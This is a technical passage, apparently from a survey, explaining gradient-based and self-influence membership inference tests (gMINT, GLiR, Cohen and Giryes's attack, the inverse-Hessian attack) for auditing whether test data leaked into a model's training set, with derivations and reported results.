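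Later work from the Autonomous University of Madrid reports much higher figures. The group's Membership Inference Test (MINT) is designed for audits in which the developer cooperates. According to *Active Membership Inference Test (aMINT)* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2025), the standard version requires access to the trained model and some of its training data, which the auditor uses to train a classifier to recognise the rest. The first versions used activations as the classifier's input. The gradient version, gMINT, instead uses the gradient updates that training applies to each weight, called "Weight Modifiers" in *gMINT* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2025). *gMINT* reports near-perfect detection on image classifiers of several designs and four benchmark datasets, with 100% in most scenarios.

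Mancera, DeAlcala and colleagues (2025), in *Is My Text in Your AI Model?*, applied the same idea to text classifiers. They computed the gradient on each known member and non-member, kept the entries from a few layers, and trained a three-layer network to output the probability of membership. For some models, the results depended heavily on the number of known examples. For BERT, a widely used language network, trained to sort news articles by topic, the AUC was 0.96 with 2,500 known members and 2,500 known non-members, but 0.74 with 750 of each. An adapted version of the group's earlier activation-based test had an AUC of about 0.5 on all six datasets, while the gradient-based test averaged between 0.97 and 0.99.

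These figures are hard to compare with the modest ones for image classifiers. The text classifiers made 50 passes over their training data, which gives a network ample opportunity to memorise it. Mancera and colleagues also did not compare gMINT with a simple loss threshold, which might have separated many of the same examples.

A trained classifier can also learn to separate examples by their content instead of their membership. When Mancera and colleagues drew the non-members from all six datasets instead of only the model's training dataset, the AUC for BERT on news articles, with 750 known members and 750 known non-members, rose from 0.74 to 0.93. They attribute the general improvement in this setting to the different content of the added texts. The classifier could get some answers right by recognising that a film review is not a news article. An auditor who trains such a classifier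 on a developer's photographs and on non-members from another source risks the same mistake, and would then flag any test image that merely resembles the training set.

The same problem affects gradient tests on large language models. In *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach small additional weight matrices to a model's layers and compute the gradient of the loss on a text with respect to these matrices, without updating any weights. They describe each gradient matrix by eight numbers: two for its size, two for how far its largest entries lie from the centre of the matrix, and four for how concentrated or spread out it is. A small classifier is trained on these features for 30% of the labelled texts and tested on the rest. On WikiMIA, a standard collection of member and non-member texts, it reached an AUC of 0.96 with LLaMA-7B, against 0.82 for the best test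 that used only token probabilities. Leaving out the size features lowered the AUC by only 0.02, so size is not essential when the other features are present. But on MIMIR, a harder benchmark whose members and non-members are similar texts, the AUC for ordinary web pages was between 0.57 and 0.59. A classifier trained on scientific papers and tested on WikiMIA scored 0.66, and one trained on WikiMIA and tested on scientific papers scored 0.68, so much of what the classifier learns is evidently specific to one dataset.

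### GLiR: looking for an image in a training step

All these tests look for a difference in the finished model. The gradient likelihood-ratio test, GLiR, looks at the training steps themselves. Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, start from the fact that each step of stochastic gradient descent uses only the average gradient $m$ of a batch of $n$ examples. Let $\mu$ be the average gradient over the whole population of images, and $g$ the gradient on the candidate image. If the candidate was not in the batch, $m$ should be close to $\mu$. If it was, its own gradient makes up one $n$-th of the average and shifts the expected value of $m$ by $(g-\mu)/n$ towards $g$. The test measures whether $m$ is closer to $g$ than chance would explain:

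1. Compute the gradients on some background images with the weights as they were at that step, and estimate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the entries of the gradient vary together.
2. Compute the distance between the batch average and the candidate's gradient, $S = (n-1)\,(m-g)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (m-g)$.
3. Compute how unusual the candidate's gradient is, $K = (g-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (g-\mu)$.
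4. From $K$, the batch size and the number of weights $d$, work out how probable a distance as small as $S$ would be for a non-member. The calculation uses a noncentral chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared normal variables whose means are not all zero.
5. Add up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the observed steps, and flag the image if the total is below a threshold.

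GLiR needs no reference models, because the distribution in step 4 follows from the central limit theorem. For a single training step, Leemann and colleagues prove that no test based on the batch average can do better than GLiR, provided that the batch is large and the tester knows $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. They also show that, for a typical image, the scores of members and non-members behave like two normal distributions about $\sqrt{d/n}$ standard deviations apart, so detection gets easier with more weights and harder with larger batches. Unusual images, which have a large $K$, are easier to detect, as Carlini and colleagues also found for LiRA.

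In their small image experiment, Leemann and colleagues took a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on one batch of 500 CIFAR-10 images. That layer has 650 weights, so the formula puts the two distributions 1.14 standard deviations apart. An ideal test would find about 12% of the members at an FPR of 1%. The real test did somewhat worse because it had to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. Observing five steps instead of one helped only a little because the gradients barely change from one step to the next. If the steps were independent, the separation would have more than doubled.

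At a false positive rate of 1%, GLiR found up to ten times as many members as LiRA after five training steps, when LiRA did not work at all. This comparison favors GLiR, because after five steps a network has hardly begun to fit its training images and its losses reveal little about them. LiRA began to work when Leemann and colleagues trained for longer.

The main obstacle to detecting test-data leakage this way is that the tester needs the average gradient of each batch, which a finished model does not contain. With plain gradient descent, the tester can recover it by subtracting the weights just after a step from the weights just before it and dividing by the step size. But developers who save checkpoints usually leave many steps between them, so their checkpoints give only a sum over many batches. Leemann and colleagues have in mind federated learning, where several parties train one model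 together and send their updates to a central server. Nasr and colleagues' attack also did better in that setting, improving from 74.3% to 79.2% on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet for a server that only observed the updates.

The size of the covariance matrix also limits the test. The matrix has about 420,000 entries for 650 weights, but it would have 100 trillion for a network with ten million weights. A tester therefore has to restrict the test to a small part of the network or approximate the matrix.

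*LeakBoost* uses a version of GLiR that tests the candidate's own gradient in the model under test. It assumes that this gradient follows a normal distribution, centred on the population's average gradient for non-members and shifted towards the training set's average gradient for members. *LeakBoost* first optimises an altered copy of the image against the model's layers, to bring out differences between members and non-members, and then runs the test on the copy. The proof that GLiR is optimal does not directly apply to this version, because it concerns the average gradient of a batch that may contain the candidate. Both versions use $\Sigma$ to give less weight to directions in which gradients vary a lot from image to image, while self-influence weights directions by the curvature of the training loss.

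## Self-influence as a sign of membership

The weighting by curvature in self-influence comes from working out how the trained weights would change if one example counted slightly more in training.

### Deriving influence from a small extra weight

Influence functions come from robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern classifiers. Suppose training minimises the average loss over $n$ examples,

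$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i),$$

and reaches its minimum at $\hat\theta$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(\theta; z)$ and ends at slightly different weights $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. The gradient is zero at the new minimum:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon; z) = 0 .$$

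Since $\nabla R$ was zero at the old minimum, the first term is about $H(\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$ for a small step, where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$. The second term is about $\epsilon g$, where $g$ is the gradient on $z$ at the old minimum. Solving for the step gives

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} g .$$

This step changes the loss on another example, with gradient $g'$, by about $-\epsilon\, g'^\top H^{-1} g$. Dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence of $z$ on that example, and putting $g' = g$ gives the influence of $z$ on itself. At a proper minimum this is never positive, because extra weight on an example can only lower its own loss. It is simpler to drop the minus sign and write self-influence as

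$$s = g^\top H^{-1} g .$$

Each training example has a weight of $1/n$ in the training loss, so removing a member with self-influence $s$ raises the model's loss on it by about $s/n$, and adding a non-member lowers the model's loss on it by about $s/n$. A tester with the model's parameters and some training data can compute $s$ for any labelled image.

To compare $s$ with the gradient norm, split $g$ into its components along the eigenvectors $u_k$ of the Hessian, the directions in which the curvature takes a single value $\lambda_k$:

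$$s = \sum_k \frac{(g \cdot u_k)^2}{\lambda_k} .$$

If every $\lambda_k$ were 1, this would be the squared gradient norm. But if a gradient has a component of 1 in both a steep direction with curvature 10 and a flat direction with curvature 0.1, the steep direction adds 0.1 to the score and the flat one adds 10. Koh and Liang explain the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Moving the weights in a steep direction to fit one image would raise the loss on many others, while moving them in a flat direction would raise it only a little.

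### Computing the score without inverting the Hessian

For a network with $p$ weights, the Hessian $H$ has $p^2$ entries and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, so calculating $H^{-1}g$ directly is infeasible. The product $Hv$ of the Hessian with a vector $v$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$, and computing it for one example takes only about as long as computing a gradient. Two standard methods find $H^{-1}g$ using only such products.

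The conjugate gradient method computes $H^{-1}g$ by minimising $\tfrac{1}{2}t^\top H t - g^\top t$, whose derivative, $Ht - g$, is zero at $t = H^{-1}g$. In exact arithmetic the method reaches the minimum in $p$ steps, and it usually comes close in far fewer, but each step requires a pass through the whole training set.

The other method uses a matrix version of the series $1/(1-x) = 1 + x + x^2 + \dots$. If all the curvatures lie between 0 and 1, which rescaling the loss can ensure at a minimum, then $H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$. The tester starts from $r_0 = g$ and repeats

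$$r_j = g + (I - H)\, r_{j-1} .$$

In a version called LiSSA, each step replaces $H$ with the Hessian on one random training example or a small batch, and the tester averages several runs to reduce the noise. With a single weight, $H = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. With $H = 0.01$, the correct value is 100, but the estimate is only 64 after 100 steps. The estimate therefore converges most slowly in flat directions, which can contribute most to self-influence.

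Koh and Liang tested both methods on logistic regression, which has a convex loss, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Both closely predicted how removing a training digit and retraining would change the loss on a test digit. LiSSA needed ten runs of 5,000 steps. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) say that deep networks usually require hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products. They also review EK-FAC, a non-iterative method that ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices that are easy to invert. They argue that its error is smaller than LiSSA's for large models, though their error bound assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exact.

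### What deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the training loss is smooth and strictly convex, and that training has reached its single minimum. Deep networks generally don't meet these assumptions. Developers often stop training before the average gradient reaches zero. The loss also has many minima, and a retrained network may end up in a different one. Where training stops, the Hessian can have zero eigenvalues, which make it non-invertible, or negative eigenvalues, which can make $s$ negative.

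The usual repair is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which is computed as if the network's outputs were linear in the weights and never has negative curvature, and then to apply damping. Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature, so the score becomes $g^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} g$. This makes the calculation stable, but it also gives all directions with curvature far below $\lambda$ nearly the same weight, $1/\lambda$, so heavy damping pushes the score back towards the squared gradient norm.

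Zhu and Cangelosi cite several studies in which influence estimates for deep networks disagreed with the results of retraining. A membership test can still work if the estimated loss changes for individual images are somewhat wrong, as long as the scores of members and non-members differ.

### Why members score low and mislabelled members score high

Two findings about self-influence seem to contradict each other. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the MNIST training images by self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous. They interpret a high score as a sign that the model found a training example hard to fit. But in *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions*, Cohen and Giryes (2022) found that the members of their image classifiers' training sets all scored close to zero, while many non-members had extreme scores, so a high score indicated that the model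 had not trained on the image.

Least-squares regression, where every quantity has an exact formula, shows how both can be true. The model predicts a number $y$ as $x^\top\theta$, and the loss is half the squared error. For a given example, $e$ is the error when the model is fitted to all the other examples. The example's leverage $h$ (unrelated to the feature vector $h$ of the last section) is a number between 0 and 1. If the example is in the training set and its $y$ goes up by 1, the model's prediction for it goes up by $h$. Training on the example reduces its error from $e$ to $(1-h)e$.

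The gradient is the error times $x$, apart from its sign, so self-influence is the squared error times $x^\top H^{-1} x$. Using the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average, which only divides all scores by about $n$, this second factor equals $h$ if the example is in the training set and $h/(1-h)$ if it is not. The two scores are therefore

$$s_{\text{non-member}} = \frac{e^2 h}{1-h}, \qquad s_{\text{member}} = e^2 (1-h)^2 h ,$$

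and membership multiplies the score by $(1-h)^3$. Two of the three factors of $1-h$ come from the smaller error, which also shows in the loss. The third comes from the Hessian, because an example in the training set adds curvature in its own direction.

Here are the numbers for three invented examples:

| Example | $e$ | $h$ | Squared error, non-member | Squared error, member | Self-influence, non-member | Self-influence, member |
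|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Unusual | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Unusual and mislabelled | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |

The mislabelled example scores 0.125 as a member, which is six times the score of the correctly labelled unusual member and nearly ten times that of the ordinary one, so it would come first in a ranking of the training set. Zhu and Cangelosi made this kind of comparison, between members. Cohen and Giryes compared members with non-members, and the mislabelled example's score is low by that comparison, at an eighth of what it would be if the example were a non-member.

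For the unusual example, membership divides self-influence by 8 and the squared error by only 4. This larger shift does not necessarily make self-influence the better detector, because a tester sees one score per image and knows neither $e$ nor what the image would have scored with the opposite membership. In the first two rows of the table, a threshold of 0.15 on the squared error separates members from non-members perfectly. No threshold on self-influence does, because the unusual member (0.02) scores higher than the ordinary non-member (0.018). Differences in leverage spread the self-influence scores out by more than membership shifts them.

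Other values give the opposite result. If the ordinary example has $e = 0.8$ and $h = 0.2$, its squared error is 0.41 even as a member, well above the unusual non-member's 0.16, so no loss threshold classifies both examples correctly. Its self-influence is 0.08 as a member and 0.16 as a non-member, and a self-influence threshold of 0.1 classifies both correctly. Only experiments can show which score works better, because the answer depends on how $e$ and $h$ vary together over real images and on how many near copies, which lower an image's leverage, are in the training set.

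### Cohen and Giryes's attack

Cohen and Giryes started from a different idea. They expected a training image to have a large influence on the losses of other images with the same label, and a non-member to have little. Checking this would take one influence estimate for every pair of images, so they used each image's influence on itself as a shortcut. Their test calls an image a member if it meets two conditions:

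1. Its self-influence lies between two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$.
2. The model classifies it correctly.

The tester needs some known members and non-members to set the thresholds. The procedure tries 1,000 values for $\tau_1$ around the lowest member score and 1,000 for $\tau_2$ around the highest, and keeps the pair with the best balanced accuracy. The second condition is the gap test, so the attack amounts to the gap test with extreme scores excluded.

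With the true inverse Hessian at a minimum, all scores would have the same sign and one threshold would be enough. But Cohen and Giryes's scores are far from the exact formula, because they ran the recursive series for a single step, reasoning that only one example is involved. Apart from scaling, one step gives $2g - Hg$ in place of $H^{-1}g$, so the score is $2\|g\|^2 - g^\top H g$. This is the squared gradient norm with a correction for curvature, and it can have either sign. The experiments are therefore better evidence about a modified gradient norm than about self-influence in the strict sense.

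For the main experiment, they trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class collection of small photographs. The training sets ranged from 100 to 25,000 images, and each network trained for up to 400 passes without augmentation (random cropping and flipping). Half of the members, with an equal number of non-members, served to set the thresholds, and the other half to test them. The rivals were the gap test, an output-based attack from a public toolbox, and a label-only attack that measures how far an image must change before its predicted label flips. With 25,000 training images, the balanced accuracies were:

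| Dataset | Model's test accuracy | Gap test | Label-only | Output-based | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 0.616 | 0.764 | 0.789 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.9% | 0.762 | 0.888 | 0.927 | 0.949 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.1% | 0.877 | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.964 |

Self-influence came first on only one of the three datasets. It did better with less training data, beating the next-best method by 4 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 to 20,000 training images. All of these networks had memorised their training images, with training accuracies of nearly 100%, so every method that uses more than the predicted label scores high.

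The output-based attack used for comparison was also weaker than it should have been. With 100 training images, it scored 0.540 on CIFAR-10 and 0.460 on CIFAR-100, while the gap test scored 0.890 and 1.000. An attack that receives the probabilities and the true label can always reproduce the gap test, so the low scores must come from poor fitting and are weak evidence of how much the outputs reveal about membership. In a later re-test, self-influence only matched a plain loss threshold.

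Cohen and Giryes also tested their method on the public CIFAR-100 DenseNet on which Nasr and colleagues' white-box attack was right 74.3% of the time. Ordinary self-influence was right 72.4% of the time, and a version that accounts for augmentation reached 74.7%. The second version matches Nasr and colleagues' attack but fits only two numbers instead of training a neural network. The toolbox's output-based attack reached 70.2% on the same model, so access to the weights added about 4 points.

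The attack's main weakness for finding leaked test images is its false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the thresholds classify practically all the members and 45% of the non-members as members. In a test set of 10,000 images with 100 leaks, the attack would flag the 100 leaked images and about 4,400 others. On CIFAR-100, the false-positive rate is 10%, so the attack would wrongly flag about 990 images. Cohen and Giryes chose their thresholds for balanced accuracy and did not report the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, which later work measured.

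The attack needs very few known members, which makes it more practical for an outside tester. In the final version of the paper, Cohen and Giryes report that setting the thresholds from just ten known examples lowered the attack's accuracy only slightly.

### Allowing for crops and flips

Most image classifiers train with augmentation. The network then fits many altered versions of each picture and may never train on the original, so the original can keep a larger gradient. Cohen and Giryes found that random crops and flips widened the range of member scores, and that one of the simpler attacks then usually beat plain self-influence.

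Cohen and Giryes's remedy is to augment the image as in training. Their adapted score, adaSIF, averages $H^{-1}g$ and $g$ separately over random crops and flips of the image, then takes the product of the two averages. It uses 128 altered copies for the average gradient, and repeats the estimate of $H^{-1}g$ eight times with eight copies each. The results below are for ResNet-18 with 25,000 training images. The gap test's figures come from its formula and the accuracies that Cohen and Giryes report.

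| Dataset | Test accuracy with augmentation | Gap test | adaSIF | Self-influence on the network without augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 0.549 | 0.662 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 0.682 | 0.898 | 0.949 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.0% | 0.805 | 0.964 | 0.964 |

Cohen and Giryes report that adaSIF beat all its rivals on these networks by a wide margin. The CIFAR-10 classifier, with 90% test accuracy, is the closest of the three to a model that someone might want to audit. On that network, adaSIF flagged 98% of the members but also 66% of the non-members. The averaging method mattered little, since simply averaging eight ordinary self-influence scores gave 0.667.

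A further test in the final version used networks trained with differential privacy, which limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to every training step. Every attack fell to a balanced accuracy between 0.50 and 0.53, and self-influence stayed within 0.001 of the gap test on all three datasets. When training leaves no clear difference in gradients between members and non-members, any accuracy above chance in the self-influence attack comes from its requirement of a correct prediction.

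The method trains no reference models, but it is slow compared with looking at the outputs. Cohen and Giryes timed the attacks on ResNet-18 and Tiny ImageNet with one graphics card. The last column scales their times per image up to a test set of 10,000:

| Attack | Setting the thresholds | Per image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based | 165 s | 0.22 ms | 2 s |
| Self-influence | 4.7 h | 0.66 s | 1.8 h |
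| adaSIF | 5.3 h | 16 s | 45 h |
| Label-only | 7.9 h | 23 s | 63 h |

Scoring about 25,000 known examples takes most of the 4.7 hours, so a tester who uses only ten avoids nearly all of that time. For adaSIF, using one estimate of $H^{-1}g$ instead of eight lowers accuracy only slightly and, according to Cohen and Giryes, cuts the running time by a factor of eight.

### Predicting which members are most exposed

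*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses the same formula to try to predict, from a single trained model, which members LiRA finds most easily.

An image is easy for LiRA to find if training on it lowers its loss a lot. For least squares with normally distributed features, Dorseuil and colleagues prove that the expected drop in squared error is, to first order,

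$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon^2\,\bar h}{n-p},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the example's error under the true relationship, $\bar h$ is a version of leverage that measures how far its features lie from the average, $n$ is the number of training examples and $p$ the number of features. An example is exposed if it is both unusual and hard to predict, and the exposure of any one example shrinks as the training set grows.

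Self-influence estimates this drop for a member, but underestimates it when leverage is high. In the table of invented examples, removing the unusual member raises its loss (half the squared error) by 0.06, from 0.02 to 0.08, but its self-influence is only 0.02. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore also use a second estimate, the Newton step, which removes the example's own curvature from the Hessian. In least squares, this divides the self-influence by $1-h$ and gives 0.04, which is closer but still too low.

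For deep networks, they applied both formulas to the last layer only, treating the features that reach it as fixed inputs. They then trained 200 reference models for each dataset, measured how often LiRA judged each image's membership correctly, and picked out the most exposed 1% of members, those LiRA judged correctly most often. The table shows what share of these members appears in the top 5% of each ranking. The top 5% of a random ranking would contain about 5% of them.

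| Network and images | Loss | Gradient norm | Self-influence | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| Linear classifier on pretrained features, blood cells | 74.3% | 82.3% | 87.1% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-50, 100 ImageNet classes | 22.1% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 18.3% |

On the first three datasets, leverage adds useful information to the loss. Scoring the CIFAR-10 model takes about 30 seconds, while training the 200 reference models takes 13 hours. On the ImageNet classes, the loss alone did slightly better. Some of those networks had reached 99% training accuracy, and their scores ranked the images in nearly the same order as the loss did (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100). Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the approximate Hessian, which they had to use because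 the last layer was larger, also hurt the results.

On CIFAR-10, self-influence computed over the whole network ranked images worse than the last-layer version. Its top 1% contained 15% of the most exposed images, against 24% for the last-layer version and 17% for the loss. It also took over two hours per model. The solver converged only with a damping of 10, so the worse ranking may be due more to the damping than to the earlier layers.

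These rankings predict how well LiRA would do on an image over many training runs, not whether the image was a member. Dorseuil and colleagues state that the rankings don't measure an image's vulnerability in one particular model. An adjusted version also ranks non-members, and on CIFAR-10 it placed 79% of the most exposed non-members in its top 5%. A high score therefore cannot show that an image was in the training set. Cohen and Giryes's attack instead treats low scores as the sign of membership. When both examples in the table are members, the unusual one has a higher score than the ordinary one, and its score also changes more with membership. LiRA can detect that change, but a single threshold for all images may miss it.

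Xu and Tan (2025) define "self-influence" differently in *Optimizing membership inference attacks against low self-influence samples by distilled shadow models*, as the log-odds of the true class under the model being tested minus the average log-odds under reference models that did not train on the image. Members tend to score high on this measure, and Xu and Tan found that LiRA often misses those that score low. For the offline version of LiRA with one variance for all images, this follows from the definition, because LiRA's score then depends only on that difference and increases with it.

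An auditor could use Dorseuil and colleagues' ranking to choose the test images on which LiRA is most likely to give a clear result, and use the reference models on those. The exact formula depends on whether the image is a member, which the auditor does not yet know, but the member and non-member versions differ mainly for images with high leverage.

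## Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

Gradient norms and self-influence have so far added little to what the loss reveals about membership. These scores may fail to use relevant information in the weights, or a finished model's weights may contain no information about membership beyond what its losses reveal. An influential theoretical argument supports the second explanation.

### The argument that the loss is enough

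Training the same network twice on the same images gives different weights, because the program picks its batches at random. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, therefore treat the finished weights as a random draw. They assume that the draw follows a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under which a setting of the weights becomes exponentially less likely as its training loss rises:

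$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell(\theta; z_i)\Big).$$

The sum runs over the training examples $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ measures how random training is. As $T$ approaches zero, training always ends at the weights with the lowest loss.

Suppose the tester knows the whole training set except for one doubtful example $z$. Let $p_0(\theta)$ be the distribution of the weights when training leaves $z$ out. Putting $z$ in adds $\ell(\theta; z)$ to the training loss, which multiplies the probability of each $\theta$ by $e^{-\ell(\theta; z)/T}$. Dividing by the new total, so that the probabilities again sum to 1, gives

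$$p_1(\theta) = \frac{p_0(\theta)\, e^{-\ell(\theta; z)/T}}{\int p_0(t)\, e^{-\ell(t; z)/T}\, dt},$$

and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

$$\log\frac{p_1(\theta)}{p_0(\theta)} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta; z)}{T}, \qquad \tau(z) = -T \log \int p_0(t)\, e^{-\ell(t; z)/T}\, dt .$$

The threshold $\tau(z)$ is a kind of average, weighted towards low values, of the loss on $z$ over all the models that training without $z$ could produce. It depends on the image and the other training data. The weights of the model under test affect the likelihood ratio only through their loss on the image, $\ell(\theta; z)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test can beat a threshold on this ratio. LiRA has to assume that one number per image summarizes the model adequately. Under a Boltzmann distribution, this is provably true, and gradients or hidden activations add nothing.

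The ratio is easiest to interpret at $T = 1$. Since $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability of the true class, the ratio is then the model's probability for that class divided by the average probability under models that did not train on the image. This is close to the ratio RMIA uses. For the half-hidden frog in the earlier example, the ratio is about 3.3, so a tester who started at even odds should be 77% sure that the model trained on the image.

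A separate threshold for each image should therefore work better than a single loss threshold. Sablayrolles and colleagues tried both on a small network trained on 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The single threshold was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 77.6% for separate thresholds set with 30 reference models. Carlini and colleagues later found that calibrating for each image helps mostly at low false-positive rates, which the earlier comparison did not measure.

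A tester who does not know the rest of the training set has to average over all the training sets that could have produced the model. The weights may help show which of those sets is most likely, so the argument is strongest for a tester who does know the rest.

Oddly, the same paper includes a gradient test that beats the single loss threshold. To distinguish members from non-members of a logistic regression that separates trucks from boats, Sablayrolles and colleagues trained a second model, with weights $\theta_0$, on separate images and computed

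$$-(\theta - \theta_0) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_0; z).$$

With 400 images, this test was right 57.0% of the time and the loss threshold 54.4%. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. This does not contradict the theory, because to first order the expression equals $\ell(\theta_0; z) - \ell(\theta; z)$, the loss under a model that did not train on the image minus the loss under the model being tested. The gain probably comes more from the reference model than from the gradient. The test does not work on neural networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their internal channels in a different order, which makes subtracting their weights meaningless.

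According to Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, the claim that black-box access is enough has deterred researchers from exploring white-box tests. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still gives this claim as a reason to study only black-box tests.

### Why stochastic gradient descent breaks the argument

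Suri and colleagues accept the likelihood ratio but reject the Boltzmann distribution for the trained weights. Training with Langevin dynamics produces that distribution by shrinking the steps towards zero and adding random noise of equal strength in every direction. Stochastic gradient descent keeps its steps well above zero, and its noise comes from the random choice of batch. Near a minimum, that noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply.

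Suppose the training loss around a minimum $\theta^*$ is a quadratic bowl, with a curvature of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Under a Boltzmann distribution, the variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the curvature, so it is 100 times as large in the flat direction. Under stochastic gradient descent, the steep direction pulls the weights back 100 times as strongly, but its noise also has 100 times the variance, and the two effects cancel. With small steps and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the formulas that Suri and colleagues take from earlier mathematical work give the same variance in every direction:

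$$v = \frac{\eta\, L_*}{|B|\,(1-\mu)} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L_*$ the average training loss at the minimum, $|B|$ the batch size, and $\mu$ the momentum (the share of each step that carries over into the next).

Moving the weights one unit away from the minimum raises the loss by 5 in the steep direction and by 0.05 in the flat one. Under a Boltzmann distribution, the position in the flat direction is far more likely, but stochastic gradient descent reaches both about equally often. With stochastic gradient descent, the probability of the weights therefore depends on their distance from the minimum, which the training loss alone does not determine.

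There are two possible minima, $\theta_0^*$ for the training set without $z$ and $\theta_1^*$ for the training set with it. The log-likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{\|\theta - \theta_0^*\|^2 - \|\theta - \theta_1^*\|^2}{2v},$$

so $z$ is probably a member if the weights lie closer to the minimum that includes it.

### The inverse-Hessian attack

The tester does not know where either minimum is, but can estimate how far away it is and in what direction. In a quadratic bowl the gradient at $\theta$ is $H(\theta - \theta^*)$, so multiplying the gradient by $H^{-1}$ gives $\theta - \theta^*$. Let $g$ be the gradient on $z$, and $L_0$ the summed loss on the other members divided by the size $n$ of the training set. Define

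$$b = H^{-1} g, \qquad r = H^{-1} \nabla L_0(\theta).$$

Then $\theta - \theta_0^* = r$ and $\theta - \theta_1^* = r + b/n$, if the Hessian is the same with and without $z$. Inserting these into the ratio and dropping constant factors leaves

$$-\Big(\frac{\|b\|^2}{n} + 2\, r \cdot b\Big).$$

This is the core of the inverse-Hessian attack. The full score also includes the loss on $z$, because real steps are not infinitely small, and two very small terms from weight decay.

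The first term is the size of the example's Newton step, $b$, which is the shift in the weights from the influence derivation, apart from sign and scale. (Dorseuil and colleagues use "Newton step" for a different quantity.) Self-influence, $g \cdot b$, divides by the curvature in each direction. The squared length of $b$ divides by the square of the curvature, so it gives flat directions even more weight.

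The second term measures how well the example's step aligns with the step computed from the remaining data. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and training minimises its squared distance to a list of numbers, so that the weight ends at their mean. The tester knows that the list contains 0, 1 and 2, and wants to know whether it also contains 5.

If the weight is 1, the known numbers account for it, because their gradients (1, 0 and −1) sum to zero. If the weight is 2, their gradients are 2, 1 and 0, which sum to 3, so the training set must have included some other number that raised the weight. The gradient on 5 is −3, which would bring the sum to zero. Up to constant factors, the score is $-(b^2 + 2rb)$, where $r$ is the sum of the known gradients and $b$ is the gradient on 5. With a weight of 2, $r = 3$ and $b = -3$, so the score is 9. With a weight of 1, $r = 0$ and $b =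 -4$, so the score is −16.

The same holds for any number of weights. If training reaches its minimum exactly, a member scores $+\|b\|^2/n$ and a non-member scores $-\|b\|^2/n$. The alignment $r \cdot b$ separates the two cases because it is negative for members and zero for non-members, whereas the length of $b$ alone cannot, since it is positive in both. Real training stops slightly away from the minimum, which adds noise to the alignment.

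Suri and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets, training 128 models on random halves of each. Purchase-100 contains shopping records with 600 features in 100 categories, FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and MNIST-Odd contains handwritten digits to be classified as odd or even. When attacking one model, LiRA used the other 127 as reference models. For self-influence, Suri and colleagues computed the exact Hessian and dropped Cohen and Giryes's requirement that the model classify the example correctly.

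| Test | Purchase-100: AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | FashionMNIST: AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | MNIST-Odd: AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.531 | 0.00% | 0.507 | 0.10% | 0.500 | 0.09% |
| Self-influence | 0.531 | 0.10% | 0.507 | 0.10% | 0.500 | 0.10% |
| LiRA | 0.644 | 0.98% | 0.578 | 0.63% | 0.568 | 0.63% |
| Inverse-Hessian attack | 0.703 | 7.52% | 0.594 | 0.89% | 0.542 | 0.51% |

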